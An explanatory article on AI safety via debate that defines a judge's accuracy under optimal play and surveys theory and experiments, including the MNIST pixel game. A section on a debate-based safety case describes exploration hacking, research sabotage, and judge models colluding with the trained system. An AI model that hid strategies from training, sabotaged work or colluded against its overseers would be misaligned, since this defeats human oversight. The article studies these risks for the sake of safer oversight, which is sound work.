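# Measuring how well a debate judge does when the debaters play optimally

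## What a debate judge does and why optimal play is assumed

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers human supervisors cannot check unaided. Two systems argue for different answers, a judge who knows less than they do reads the argument and picks a winner, and the training process rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Researchers have since run debates with people and with language models as debaters. Whether the method is safe depends on how often the judge is right when both debaters argue as well as possible, but outside very small games, nobody has debaters that good to test a judge with.

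### Supervising a system that knows more

People can train a machine on some tasks by showing it what to do, as when they label images. They can't perform other tasks themselves but can still criticise the machine's attempts. For example, few people could work the joints of a simulated robot through a backflip, but most can recognise a backflip. Irving and colleagues were worried about tasks where even this fails, because the answer is too complicated or its flaw too subtle for a person to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but the person may be unable to tell whether the alleged flaw is real, so the criticism needs a critic too, and so on. In a debate, the two systems attack each other's claims until the remaining point of dispute is small enough for a person to decide. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) treats the same difficulty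 as one of "scalable oversight", the field's name for giving AI systems accurate feedback when the human judges have limited skill and time.

Both debaters see the question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit, after which the judge reads everything and names the winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning, and the game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. The rules reward a debater for being right only through the judge's decision. The debates are used for training, and afterwards a user can simply take the system's opening answer.

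In the original game, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Experimenters usually assign the answers instead. The honest debater then argues for the correct answer, the dishonest debater argues for a wrong one, and the experimenters see who wins.

### The hypothesis about optimal play

Optimal play means that each debater uses the strategy that does best with this particular judge against the strongest possible opponent. Irving and colleagues conjectured that optimal play in the debate game produces honest information far beyond what the judge could have worked out alone. A year later, Irving and Askell (2019) restated the hypothesis in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describing optimal play as whatever argument a human finds most convincing, with the hope that it results in true, useful answers. This definition of optimal play doesn't include truth, so the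 hypothesis that the most convincing argument is also true could be false.

The reason to expect it to hold is the 2018 paper's central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If so, a liar who meets a capable opponent loses, honesty becomes the winning strategy, and training pushes both debaters towards it. The game then settles at an equilibrium, where neither debater can gain by changing only its own strategy, and both tell the truth as persuasively as they can. Irving and colleagues regarded whether the claim holds in each setting as an empirical question. They also conceded that no practical system will reach optimal play, so behaviour near it is what matters, and that their hope for honesty there was "far from a solid argument."

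More recent work still relies on this assumption. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety argument that depends on the claims that training has brought the debaters to an approximate equilibrium and that a system at such an equilibrium gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases. They do not think anyone can make the full argument convincingly yet.

Some critics doubt the hypothesis even for perfect debaters. The online essay *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question* considers a judge who cares about consequences. Asked what 2 + 2 is, one debater says 4. The other offers a workable plan for reducing the risk of human extinction and argues convincingly that rewarding this plan would do more good than rewarding arithmetic. The judge may well pick the plan, in which case the best strategy has little to do with the question. The essay makes this claim more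 confidently for debaters with perfect knowledge and unlimited computation than for debaters with a fixed amount of either. One reader replied that a judge can mark "4" as correct and still use the plan. The essay also acknowledges that a fixed list of permitted answers removes the problem for practical purposes, but makes the system narrower. Experiments that assign one right and one wrong answer in advance largely avoid the objection in this way, but a system meant to answer open questions would not.

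### One path through the tree of arguments

Irving and Askell use a holiday example to explain how a short exchange can settle a question with hundreds of relevant considerations. Somebody asks where to go on vacation. Red says Alaska and Blue says Bali. Red objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Blue answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. Red can think of no further objection, so Bali wins.

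The debaters left a lot unsaid. Red might have complained that Bali is too hot, and Blue would have replied that this traveller prefers too hot to too cold. Red would then have said that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and Blue would have pointed out that it is January. They could also have argued about the cost of the flight and the jet lag. All the possible statements and replies form a tree. The full reason for choosing Bali is the whole tree, but the judge sees only one path through it. For a serious question, the whole tree would be far too large for anyone to read.

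The judge can learn the result of the whole tree from one path if the debaters know where the other paths lead. If Red can foresee how each line of argument would go, Red plays the passport objection because no other reply has a better chance. If that objection fails, the complaint about the heat would have failed too. The reasoning is the same as in chess or Go. Each possible end of the debate has the value 1 if the judge would rule for Bali there and 0 if the judge would rule for Alaska. We value earlier positions by working backwards from these ends. A position where Blue speaks next has the highest value among Blue's possible replies, and a position where Red speaks next has the lowest among Red's. The value of the opening position is the result of the whole tree, and two debaters who always choose a best reply reach an end with that value.

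A single mistake by a debater can break the equality. If Red misses a winning objection to Bali, the path ends at 1 although the tree is worth 0, and the traveller goes to Bali. If Blue has never heard of expedited passports, the path ends at 0 although the tree is worth 1. Both errors can happen even if the judge evaluates every statement in the debate correctly. Irving and Askell accept that answers get worse when debaters are bad at predicting which debates they will win, but they hope that misleading behaviour will still be a losing strategy if the two sides are reasonably well matched.

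The end of a debate also depends on the debaters. It ends when one of them sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind and resigns, even if the judge felt ready to decide earlier. A judge who stopped at the second statement might have thought Bali obviously right, having forgotten about the passport, and one who stopped at the third would have picked Alaska. A debater also may not improve its answer during the debate. If the debater who opened with Alaska switches to Hawaii, it loses, since Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. This rule makes sense for players who have each opened with the best answer available, though it would be strange for people who hope to learn from each other.

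A debate between strong players can therefore be very short. In a talk in London in 2018, Askell described a buyer choosing between two bicycles who cares more about riding easily on the local hills than about saving $100. Once one debater has pointed out which bicycle handles the hills, the other can say nothing true that would change the outcome, and should concede. The buyer can learn from the concession only because a good opponent would have used a counterargument if there had been one.

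### What the judge takes on trust

The judge also has to assume optimal play during the debate, just as someone analyzing debate from outside does. Irving and colleagues built a small game in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about it before a judge who cannot see it. Each debater may reveal only one pixel. If one of them falsely says that a certain spot is green, the opponent can reveal that pixel and win. So if the opponent doesn't reveal it, the judge may take that as an admission that the spot is green. A debater can establish many facts this way without showing any of them, but the inference fails if the opponent wasn't paying attention.

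In *How should AI debate be judged?*, Abram Demski (posting as abramdemski, 2020) asked what rule a judge should follow in general. His example is a long list of numbers and a judge who can add only two at a time. In theory, the debater who claims a total also claims totals for the two halves of the list, the opponent says which half is wrong, and they keep splitting until they disagree about a single sum that the judge can do. A list of a thousand numbers takes about ten splits. But most of the transcript consists of claims about partial sums that the judge cannot verify. The judge has no basis for a verdict without trusting some of these claims, but trusting the first speaker, because a good first speaker will already have taken the right answer, gives that speaker no reason to justify anything. Demski also rejected the rule that a statement stands unless refuted, because it rewards whoever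 speaks last.

In his answer to Demski, Christiano says that if a statement goes unchallenged with N steps left in the debate, the judge should assume that its speaker could have defended it in an N-step debate. With no steps left, the judge makes a best guess. Under this rule, a debater who splits the sum and shows its parts beats one who only asserts a total, provided the opponent cannot find fault with the parts.

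Christiano cautioned that the assumption is false early in training, because the debaters still miss things, and that late in training it supports only the weaker conclusion that neither debater expected to gain much from a challenge. He said that how much a judge can infer from an answer being defensible for N steps is "basically the open research question."

A judge who follows Christiano's rule will accept a false statement that nobody challenges, and may then reach the wrong verdict. The error lowers the judge's measured accuracy, even though the opponent failed by not challenging the statement.

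### What the complexity result promises

The most ambitious claim for optimal play rests on a theorem by Irving and colleagues, who replaced the human judge with a computer program H that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. On its own, H can answer only questions that are easy to compute. If one AI system supplies evidence x for H to check, the pair can handle NP, the class of questions for which a "yes" has a short proof. If an opponent then replies with y, the answer is "yes" when there is an x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play lets a suitable H answer any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can decide with a polynomial amount of memory and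 unlimited time.

Their example is counting the primes below 2ⁿ. H can test one number for primality but cannot test all 2ⁿ of them. So one debater, Alice, states how many primes there are in the whole range and how many are in the lower half, and her opponent, Bob, says which half's count is wrong. They repeat this on the disputed half until one number remains, and H tests it. For n = 100, this takes about a hundred rounds, while a direct count would require testing about 10³⁰ numbers. If Alice told the truth at the start, Bob has no winning reply.

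The debaters now do the counting instead of the judge. Alice has to know the exact count for any range that Bob picks, and Bob has to know each time which half has the false count. If he even once picks a half that Alice counted correctly, she can defend it truthfully to the end and win with a false total. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

In cross-examination, a debater may question a separate copy of its opponent, which cannot coordinate its answers with the original, and quote the replies to the judge. According to Buhl and colleagues, this extends the result to NEXP when debaters have unlimited computation and play optimally. NEXP is the class of questions for which a "yes" has a proof that may be exponentially long and that a computer can check in exponential time. They add that it remains unclear whether debate works when the debaters' computation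 is limited. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) addressed part of this problem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. The original framework required an honest debater to be able to simulate exponentially many steps, while their protocols require only polynomially many.

Irving and colleagues described the complexity results as "analogies only", and theory and experiment differ most in the judge. The theorem's user can choose the judge, H, to fit the problem, and H never makes a mistake, whereas an experimenter has to work with people as they are. The theorem also assumes that the debaters already play optimally, without addressing how they learned to. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) treats debate as a learning problem and finds cases where an adversarial debate is not the best way to learn from a judge. It also allows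 for a judge who sometimes decides a debate wrongly.

### Good judges, bad judges and a threshold

We can only conjecture what optimal debaters would do with a fallible human judge. Irving and Askell suggested that debate works as an amplifier. Some judges have biases but drop them once somebody points them out, or can check facts but don't know where to look. Honest debaters can supply what such a judge lacks, so the verdicts become better than the judge's unaided opinion. Other judges welcome any statement that confirms a prejudice and resist evidence against it. The best strategy against such a judge is to appeal to the prejudice, which makes the verdicts worse than they would be without debate. If this picture is right, debate works only when the judge's ability is above some threshold.

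Irving and Askell, proponents of the threshold model, called it "only intuition". They wrote that the region between success and failure could be very wide, or that the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. They also did not know whether people are above or below the threshold. Askell, who described the threshold in her talk in terms of both rationality and goodness, called the idea speculative. Using teams of judges may not solve this problem, because a majority vote improves judgments that are slightly better than chance but worsens those that are slightly worse than chance.

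The conjecture explains why Irving and Askell wanted to measure judges against optimal debaters. Debate amplifies a judge's flaws only if a debater is skilled enough to find and exploit them, so a judge well below the threshold may still score highly against unskilled dishonest debaters.

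## Defining judge quality when both debaters play their best

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell describe a two-stage experiment to measure how often a judge recognises the truth when the debaters perform well. The experimenters first train the debaters to win, then measure the judge. Without the training, the result could be badly misleading. Debaters picked at random might lose whenever they lie, and the experimenters would conclude that honesty wins, although debaters with more practice would have learned to lie successfully. Irving and Askell suggest letting debaters practise against each other and keeping the ones who win most often. They concede that even then nobody would know whether a better strategy exists.

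The two stages make experiments take more work. Irving and Askell point out that a new task may require new debaters, or more training for the old ones. A new judge requires the same, because optimal play depends on the judge. Suppose the debaters have trained with judges who trust any statement that contains a number. The dishonest debater has learned to invent statistics, and the honest debater has learned to supply real ones. The experimenters then bring in judges who ignore numbers but trust anecdotes. Neither debater has learned to use anecdotes, so the dishonest one will fool the new judges less often than it could, and the honest one will help them less than it could. These effects push accuracy in opposite directions, so the experimenters can't tell whether the accuracy they measure is too high or too low.

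A study that compares 5 pools of judges on 4 tasks in 3 debate formats needs 60 training runs, one for each combination. Irving and Askell want social scientists to answer many questions that require comparisons like these, such as whether practice makes people better judges, whether teams judge better than individuals, and whether calm, factual debates are easier to judge than emotional ones.

The judge also has to stay the same while the debaters train. Irving and colleagues had debaters reveal a few pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge, a neural network that decided which debater had named the right digit. They trained the judge beforehand and left it unchanged while they computed the debaters' moves. Training it together with the debaters would have required giving it the right answers during the game, and debate is supposed to work without them.

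### Accuracy against the best opponent

This definition of judge quality assumes a fixed judge, a fixed set of questions with known answers and a fixed debate format. A strategy specifies what a debater will say on every question, whatever has happened in the debate so far. If the honest debater plays strategy h and the dishonest debater plays strategy d, A(h, d) is the percentage of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer. Since only the honest debater argues for the correct answer, A(h, d) is also the honest debater's win rate, so the honest debater wants it high and the dishonest debater wants it low.

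The accuracy that an honest strategy h can guarantee is its result against the most damaging opponent, which is the minimum of A(h, d) over all d. The best honest strategy is the one with the highest guarantee, and judge quality is that guarantee:

Q = max over h of min over d of A(h, d)

The following table is an invented example with three strategies on each side. The entries are percentages of correct verdicts.

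| | d1 | d2 | d3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 90 | 70 | 55 |
| h2 | 85 | 80 | 65 |
| h3 | 75 | 78 | 72 |

The lowest entry is 55 for h1, 65 for h2 and 72 for h3, so Q is 72. The debaters reach it when the honest debater plays h3 and the dishonest debater plays d3, and neither gains by switching strategies alone. If the honest debater switches to h2 or h1, accuracy falls to 65 or 55. If the dishonest debater switches to d1 or d2, accuracy rises to 75 or 78.

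This judge's accuracy could be 90% in an experiment where the debaters happen to play h1 and d1, or 55% in one where they play h1 and d3. The first result overstates judge quality by 18 points and the second understates it by 17. Irving and Askell were particularly worried about overstatement, because people may dislike lying or have little practice at it, which weakens only the dishonest side.

Comparisons between formats can go wrong in the same way. Irving and Askell hoped that findings that one format is reliably better than another might carry over to future AI debaters, even if the exact accuracies did not. But suppose a second format gives 75% accuracy whatever the debaters do. The first format is then 15 points better when the debaters play h1 and d1, but 3 points worse when they play optimally.

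Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, had already proposed assessing a debate design by its error under optimal play. They call a debate ε-truth promoting if its outcome is within ε of the truth in every possible state of the world and every equilibrium the debaters might play. They also define a weaker property that requires only the average error to be small. Q is also an average, so a judge with a Q of 95 could fail completely on one question in twenty.

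Their model also shows that a low Q need not be the judge's fault. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of eleven switches are on, each switch is equally likely to be on or off, and each debater may show the judge ten of them. After the honest debater shows ten, the last is still as likely to be on as off, so the judge's belief stays at 50%, and the dishonest debater has no reason to show it. The judge has to guess even though it has updated correctly on everything it saw. With one more turn each, the honest debater could show all eleven and win every time. Any figure for judge quality therefore applies only to a particular combination of judge, question set and debate format.

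*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) treats the judge's method of deciding as something to choose as well. It analyzes the lowest error possible when the judge picks the best method and the debaters then settle into whichever equilibrium is worst for that judge. Under the assumptions of its theorem, this equals the error the judge would make with no debate at all. The judge can guarantee that error by ignoring the transcript, but can't guarantee a lower one because the debaters have an equilibrium in which their statements carry no information, known in economics as a babbling equilibrium. Irving and Askell gave an extreme case of the same problem, a debate about a coin flip that only the debaters saw. The problem seems less serious where the judge can verify a quotation or a pixel, since an honest debater can then present evidence. Still, the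 result is a reason to report the judge's accuracy without debate next to any estimate of Q.

### When the order of moves matters

In the definition of Q, the honest debater commits to a strategy first, and the dishonest debater picks the most damaging reply. If the dishonest debater had to commit first, the result would be the minimum over d of the maximum over h. This value can't be lower than Q, because the honest debater gets to reply. In the table, the highest entries in the three columns are 90, 80 and 72. The smallest of these, 72, equals Q, so the order makes no difference here.

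Which debater commits first can make a large difference in other games. In another invented case, the honest debater can open with evidence or with an attack on the opponent, and the dishonest debater can fabricate facts or distort real ones. Opening with evidence gives 90% accuracy against fabrication and 50% against distortion. Opening with an attack gives 40% against fabrication and 80% against distortion. The honest debater can guarantee only 50% if it commits first, but it gets at least 80% if the dishonest debater commits first.

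The gap closes if the debaters may use mixed strategies, which means choosing at random between plans before each debate, with probabilities the opponent may know. An honest debater who chooses each opening half the time gets 65% against fabrication (the average of 90 and 40) and 65% against distortion (the average of 50 and 80). A dishonest debater who fabricates three times in eight holds either opening to 65%. By the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, both orders of commitment give the same number in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, provided mixing is allowed. This number is called the value of the game. If the definition of Q includes mixed strategies, it doesn't need to specify who commits first.

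The order also makes no difference without mixing if the debaters take turns and both know everything relevant. Kovařík and Carey note that once the question and answers are fixed, the argument in their model is a game of perfect information, like chess, so each side has a best plan without randomness. These conditions may not hold for real debaters. Irving and colleagues observed that limits on a model's capacity can make a game of perfect information behave like one with hidden information, and they also considered formats in which both sides speak at once.

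The order matters for theoretical guarantees too. In prover-estimator debate, one debater, Alice, breaks her case into smaller claims and the other, Bob, assigns each claim a probability. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that this protocol's guarantee against false answers lets Bob choose his strategy after Alice has chosen hers. Bob has a winning reply to any dishonest strategy of Alice's, but that reply can depend on her strategy in a complicated way. The paper also proposes a protocol in which honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does. The invented table has no dominant honest strategy, because h1 is best against d1, h2 against d2 and h3 against d3. If experimenters knew of a dominant honest strategy, they could fix the honest debater and search only for the strongest liar.

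### Bounding Q with best responses

Nobody can write out such a table for a real debate, since there are far too many strategies. Suppose, however, that training has produced one honest strategy h0 and one dishonest strategy d0. A best response to h0 is the dishonest strategy that does most damage to it, and a best response to d0 is the honest strategy that does best against it. Finding both would put Q between two numbers:

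min over d of A(h0, d) ≤ Q ≤ max over h of A(h, d0)

The lower bound holds because Q is the highest guarantee of any honest strategy, and h0 is one of those strategies. For the upper bound, consider the honest strategy that achieves Q. It may meet d0, so its guarantee can't exceed its result against d0. That result can't exceed the best result that any honest strategy achieves against d0. Both bounds also hold if Q allows mixed strategies.

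For h2 and d2 in the table, the lowest entry in the h2 row is 65 and the highest in the d2 column is 80, so Q lies between 65 and 80. Experimenters would have observed 80% accuracy with this pair. The honest debater is already playing its best response to d2, but the dishonest debater could lower accuracy by 15 points by switching to a better strategy.

The exploitability of a strategy is how much a specially trained opponent gains over the equilibrium result. At equilibrium the accuracy is 72, so h2 has an exploitability of 7 and d2 has one of 8. Their sum, 15, is the width of the bracket. An experimenter who doesn't know Q can't measure the two exploitabilities separately but can, in principle, measure their sum. The bracket is narrow exactly when the two strategies form an approximate equilibrium. For h3 and d3, the sum is zero and both bounds are 72.

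In practice, experimenters have to search for the best responses by training new debaters, and they may not find them. The lower bound comes out too high if they miss the most damaging liar, and the upper bound comes out too low if they miss the most effective honest reply. Suppose the fixed pair is h1 and d2, with an observed accuracy of 70%, and the true bracket runs from 55 to 80. If both searches fail to improve on the original debaters, the experimenters will report a bracket from 70 to 70, which looks like an exact measurement but excludes Q, which is 72. With h2 and d2, the same failure gives a bracket from 80 to 80, which is 8 points too high.

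A narrow bracket therefore proves nothing by itself, because weak searches produce one as reliably as strong debaters do. Each bound is a claim about every possible strategy on one side. Finding a liar who beats h0 proves that h0 is a poor strategy, but a better honest debater might beat this liar, so Q could still be high. Similarly, a better liar might exist even if an honest debater beats d0. Examples of successful debaters can widen a bracket that was too narrow, but showing that it is now wide enough requires an exhaustive search or a mathematical proof.

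Chance causes the opposite error, making the judge look worse than it is. Each accuracy is measured on a limited number of debates, so experimenters who try many liars and keep the one against which the judge scored lowest are partly selecting for luck. Irving and colleagues had a related problem in the digit game. Their liar could try all nine wrong digits on each image and won if any of them fooled the judge. The program that chose the moves was somewhat random, so the liar had nine chances to get lucky. The honest debater won 87.7% of the six-pixel games when each lie was tried once, and 88.9% when the results of three attempts at each lie were averaged. In a study with a limited set of questions, testing the selected liar again on fresh questions removes this bias.

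Testing for best responses also requires at least two more training runs for every combination of judge, task and format, one against each fixed debater. This raises the total from 60 runs to at least 180.

### Winning with the truth and choosing it

Q measures whether a debater assigned to argue for the truth wins. The method's safety depends on whether a debater free to choose its answer would choose the true one. Irving and colleagues wrote that an advantage of free choice is that "no one is forced to lie", since no player is assigned to fool the judge. They still assigned roles in their own experiments, and thought doing so was especially useful with human debaters, who may be inclined to tell the truth in ways a machine would not be. They argued that if the honest debater beats every possible liar, honesty is the best strategy, so training a debater to optimal play would make it honest.

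Kovařík and Carey make this argument precise with a model that divides a debate into an answering phase, in which both sides pick their answers at the same time, and an argumentation phase. Each pair of answers has a definite expected result when both sides argue optimally, so a debater who knows these results can treat the choice of an answer as a small game. If the true answer beats every false answer more than half the time, both debaters will choose it, because a truthful debater expects at least an even result against any opponent, while one who gives a false answer expects to lose to a truthful opponent.

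So the answers debaters choose freely depend on whether the truth wins more than half the debates on each question, while Q is an average over all the questions. Suppose two judges each have a Q of 72 on questions with two possible answers. With the first judge, the truth wins 72% of the debates on every question. With the second, it always wins on 72 questions out of 100 and always loses on the other 28. Debaters who are free to choose would give the true answer to every question with the first judge, but a false answer to 28 in 100 with the second. Average accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these judges, so an experiment should also report how often the truth wins on each question over repeated debates.

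The measured result also depends on how the wrong answer is chosen. Suppose that, in optimal debates about some question, the truth wins 80% of the time against one wrong answer, 70% against another and 40% against a third. If an experimenter picks the wrong answer at random, the truth wins about 63% of the time on average. A debater who is free to choose, and who expects a truthful opponent, will pick the third wrong answer and win 60% of the time. The liar in the digit game could choose any of the nine wrong digits, but Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, built two-option questions from multiple-choice tests by pairing the correct answer with a random wrong one. Their experiment may therefore often have left out the wrong answer that was easiest to defend.

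Kenton and colleagues also compared open debate with open consultancy. In open debate, one debater argues for the answer that the same model gives when asked the question directly, and its opponent argues for the other answer. In open consultancy, a single adviser chooses an answer and argues for it unopposed. The judge in open consultancy was equally convinced by right and wrong choices. With open debate, the judge did a little worse when the debater had chosen correctly but much better when it had chosen wrongly. If a developer used the verdicts for training, open debate would be less likely than open consultancy to reinforce the model's mistakes.

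This still doesn't test whether a debater would choose the truth in order to win. In open debate, the model picks the answer it believes, without considering what would persuade the judge, and argues for it. It also hadn't been trained with that judge. As Kenton and colleagues point out, the theory of debate guarantees accurate supervision only for debaters whose training on the judge's verdicts has converged. Their accuracy figures are values of A(h, d) for particular untrained pairs, which they use as a proxy for how useful debate would be in training.

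### An equilibrium among debaters and bounded error in judges

The safety case by Buhl and colleagues treats the debaters' shortcomings separately from the judge's. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The argument requires training to bring the debaters close to an equilibrium. It also requires human judgement to have only a limited systematic error, because otherwise debaters at that equilibrium could still give wrong answers.

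The required equilibrium is between policies, meaning everything a trained model would do across all debates. Neither debater should be able to raise its expected reward much by switching to a different policy. Training can stop making progress before this condition is met, since the debaters may have settled at a point where small changes don't help but a very different strategy would. Buhl and colleagues consider exploration hacking the main danger. A model that does this deliberately avoids trying strategies that would earn a high reward, so training can't reinforce them and the search for best responses fails. It might, for instance, never use a good counterargument so that people don't learn about it.

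One check that Buhl and colleagues suggest is to hold Alice fixed and train Bob further. If Alice's reward doesn't fall significantly, this is evidence that she wasn't holding back. But like any search for a best response, the extra training may fail to find Bob's best reply, and then Alice will look strong even if she isn't. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking robustly, and call this a major gap in their argument.

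To argue that equilibrium brings correct answers, the developer compares debate with an imaginary process called M. M writes out the whole tree of arguments, as in the holiday example, and has a judge decide at the end of every path. M is too large to run in practice. Nobody can directly check the system's answers to the questions that matter most, so the developer argues instead that debate gives nearly the same outputs as M, and that M's outputs are mostly true even after small disturbances.

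Each of these steps can fail. A flawed argument may win a debate because neither debater can find the flaw, even though M would expose it. M may also miss truths that people know from long experience but can't defend step by step, such as a researcher's sense of which project is promising. And it may accept a false conclusion if a debater uses one word in two senses in different parts of the tree and no judge sees both parts. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proves a theorem about the protocol that Buhl and colleagues had in mind. If the conclusions don't depend on a small set of evidence and the debaters claim only what they can work out, the trained system is correct with probability at least 1 − 5ε, where ε is a small error parameter. If the debaters can't break their arguments down in the required way, Alice's expected reward falls below a known threshold, so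 a developer could tell from her reward that training had failed.

M and the training process both need far more verdicts than people can give, so the case relies on simulated judges, which are models that predict what human judges would decide. Irving and colleagues suggested the same approach in 2018, and proposed checking the predictions by showing the same debates to the model and to a person. Simulation adds a second source of error. The systematic error of human judgements relative to reality must be bounded, and so must the model's systematic error relative to human judgements. Buhl and colleagues worry most that a judge model might deliberately misrepresent human opinion, perhaps in collusion with the system being trained.

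The safety case ignores random errors because they should average out over training. A judge who gives the wrong verdict at random in 10% of debates still rewards the truth in the other 90%, so the debaters still learn to tell the truth. But if a judge always believes a certain kind of false claim, the debaters learn to make that kind of claim. Q counts both kinds of error equally, so a judge with a Q of 90 could be harmless or disastrous in this safety case, depending on whether the mistakes recur on the same questions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites theoretical work by Brown-Cohen and colleagues from the same year showing that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and adds that a diverse jury may reduce the risk.

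Buhl and colleagues suggest using trial debates to measure the systematic error. In mathematics and other fields with known answers, researchers can compare verdicts with the truth, though the results may not carry over to other fields. Elsewhere, they can look for known biases but not undiscovered ones. Experiments so far support only parts of the case. For example, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests one narrow prerequisite, whether debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal than consultancy or seeing the answer alone in fields with checkable answers.

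Even with a perfect measurement, nobody knows what level of systematic error is "low enough", as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge. They can estimate roughly how many mistakes by the finished system would be tolerable. For example, if 1% of its 1,000 actions are bad, it will take about ten bad actions, which is acceptable if serious sabotage would need fifty. But there is no known way to convert the judge's error rate into the system's. Suppose a debate consists of ten successive choices between two arguments, so that it has 1,024 possible ends, and the judge is wrong at about ten of them. The dishonest debater wins if it can steer the debate to one of those ten, but the errors do no harm if the honest debater can always steer away from them. In both cases, a test on randomly chosen ends would show that the judge is about 99% accurate.

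## Choosing test questions whose answers are known

Developers want to use debate on questions whose answers they can't find in any other way. Irving and Askell point out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that if developers had another source of truth, they could train a model on it directly. But an experimenter can score a judge only by knowing which debater was right, so accuracy can be measured only on questions that don't need debate. Irving and Askell suggest starting with questions that the experimenters can answer and the judge can't, so that the judge is as ignorant as a real supervisor would be. Researchers need other methods, such as testing judges directly for systematic errors, to extend the results to questions that nobody can answer.

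### Nine criteria for a test

Irving and Askell list nine criteria for a good task. They call the eighth optional and the ninth an ideal.

| Criterion | What happens if the task breaks it |
|---|---|
| 1. The experimenters know the true answer | They can't score the verdicts, or they count some correct verdicts as mistakes |
| 2. The false answer is plausible | The truth is obvious, so any judge looks good |
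| 3. The debaters know more than the judge | The judge could answer alone, so debate has nothing to add |
| 4. A complete proof is too long for the debate | The honest debater writes out the proof and wins, whatever the opponent does |
| 5. The judge can check some facts | The judge has to guess, so even a good judge looks bad |
| 6. Nothing but the argument gives the liar away | The judge spots a nervous person, and accuracy is higher than it would be with AI debaters |
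| 7. There are enough questions, judges and debaters | Luck looks like a real difference, or hides one |
| 8. The task brings out a known bias | The experiment can't show whether debate weakens or strengthens that bias |
| 9. The task resembles real uses | The accuracy may not carry over to them |

Even the first criterion is hard to meet. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* needed code and logic problems with checkable answers, but found that most existing benchmarks were either too easy for current models or unreliably labelled. If the answer key is wrong on 5% of two-option questions, and a judge finds the truth 90% of the time whether or not the key is right, the measured accuracy will be 86%. The experimenters will also have told the honest debater to defend the false answer on the mislabelled questions.

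Sometimes it is enough to know one property the correct answers should have. Irving and Askell mention an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers about 5,000 résumés under white-sounding or African American-sounding names and found that the name changed the chance of a reply. Nobody knows which applicants deserved a call, but most people would agree that the answer shouldn't depend on the name. An experimenter could therefore test whether debate reduces the effect of the name without knowing the correct verdict on any résumé.

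Several of the criteria conflict. If experimenters can easily verify the answer to a question, the judge may find it easy too, but questions hard enough to fool the judge may have no agreed answer. Interesting questions need expert debaters, who are scarce and may have practised only telling the truth. People often disagree about the right answer to questions that provoke ethical biases.

Questions based on well-studied biases about risk have a different problem, which is that the right answer can be too easy to prove. Irving and Askell give the example of choosing between a certain $2 and a gamble that pays $1 with a probability of 40% and $3 otherwise. If the question is which option pays more on average, the liar has little chance, because an honest debater can prove in one line that the gamble is worth $2.20 on average. They suggest running many different experiments that each meet some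 of the criteria, but admit that this takes longer and could miss effects that appear only when several difficulties occur together.

### Debates about handwritten digits

Artificial tasks meet many of the criteria easily, and in some a computer can search for the best moves. For the digit game, Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. They trained the judge on a few randomly chosen non-black pixels from each image. It named the right digit 48.2% of the time with four random pixels and 59.4% with six.

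Both debaters saw the whole image, and each named a digit. They then took turns revealing one non-black pixel at a time until the judge had seen four or six pixels. Neither could lie about a pixel, but each could choose pixels that helped its case. The fixed judge gave every digit a score, and the debater whose digit scored higher won.

The debaters used Monte Carlo tree search instead of trained models. Before each move, the search tried 10,000 continuations of the game, used the judge to evaluate how each would end, and revealed the pixel it had explored most often. Because the search ran on the same judge and image as the debate itself, the debaters had none of the weaknesses that come from learning on one set of images and playing on another.

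Irving and colleagues also tried a version in which the liar didn't have to name a digit. The judge picked the highest-scoring of all ten digits, and the liar won if the judge picked a wrong one. The table shows the percentage of images on which the judge was right, averaged over games in which the honest debater moved first and games in which the liar did.

| Pixels | Random pixels | Debate, liar names no digit | Debate, liar names a digit |
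|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2 | 59.7 | 85.2 |
| 6 | 59.4 | 74.4 | 88.9 |

The middle column is more directly comparable to random pixels, because the judge chooses among ten digits in both cases. In that comparison, debate adds 11.5 points with four pixels and 15 with six. The gain is much larger when the liar has to commit to one digit. The honest debater still has to beat all nine lies, but it can answer each with different pixels.

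The search only approximates optimal play. An image with 100 non-black pixels allows about 860 billion sequences of six, so at the start of a game the program can try only a tiny fraction of them, though it can try every choice for the last pixel. Averaging three attempts at each lie changed the four-pixel result only from 83.8% to 85.2%, and the six-pixel result changed as little. Luck in the search therefore seems to have mattered little, though averaging wouldn't reveal a good move that the search missed every time.

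Most successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9 was particularly easy. Irving and colleagues think the rules probably cause this. An honest debater could refute an 8 by showing a black pixel where the 8 would need a stroke, but the game lets debaters show only non-black pixels. Changing the rules would probably correct these errors, but using a better judge might not.

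### When the truth wins in a feature debate

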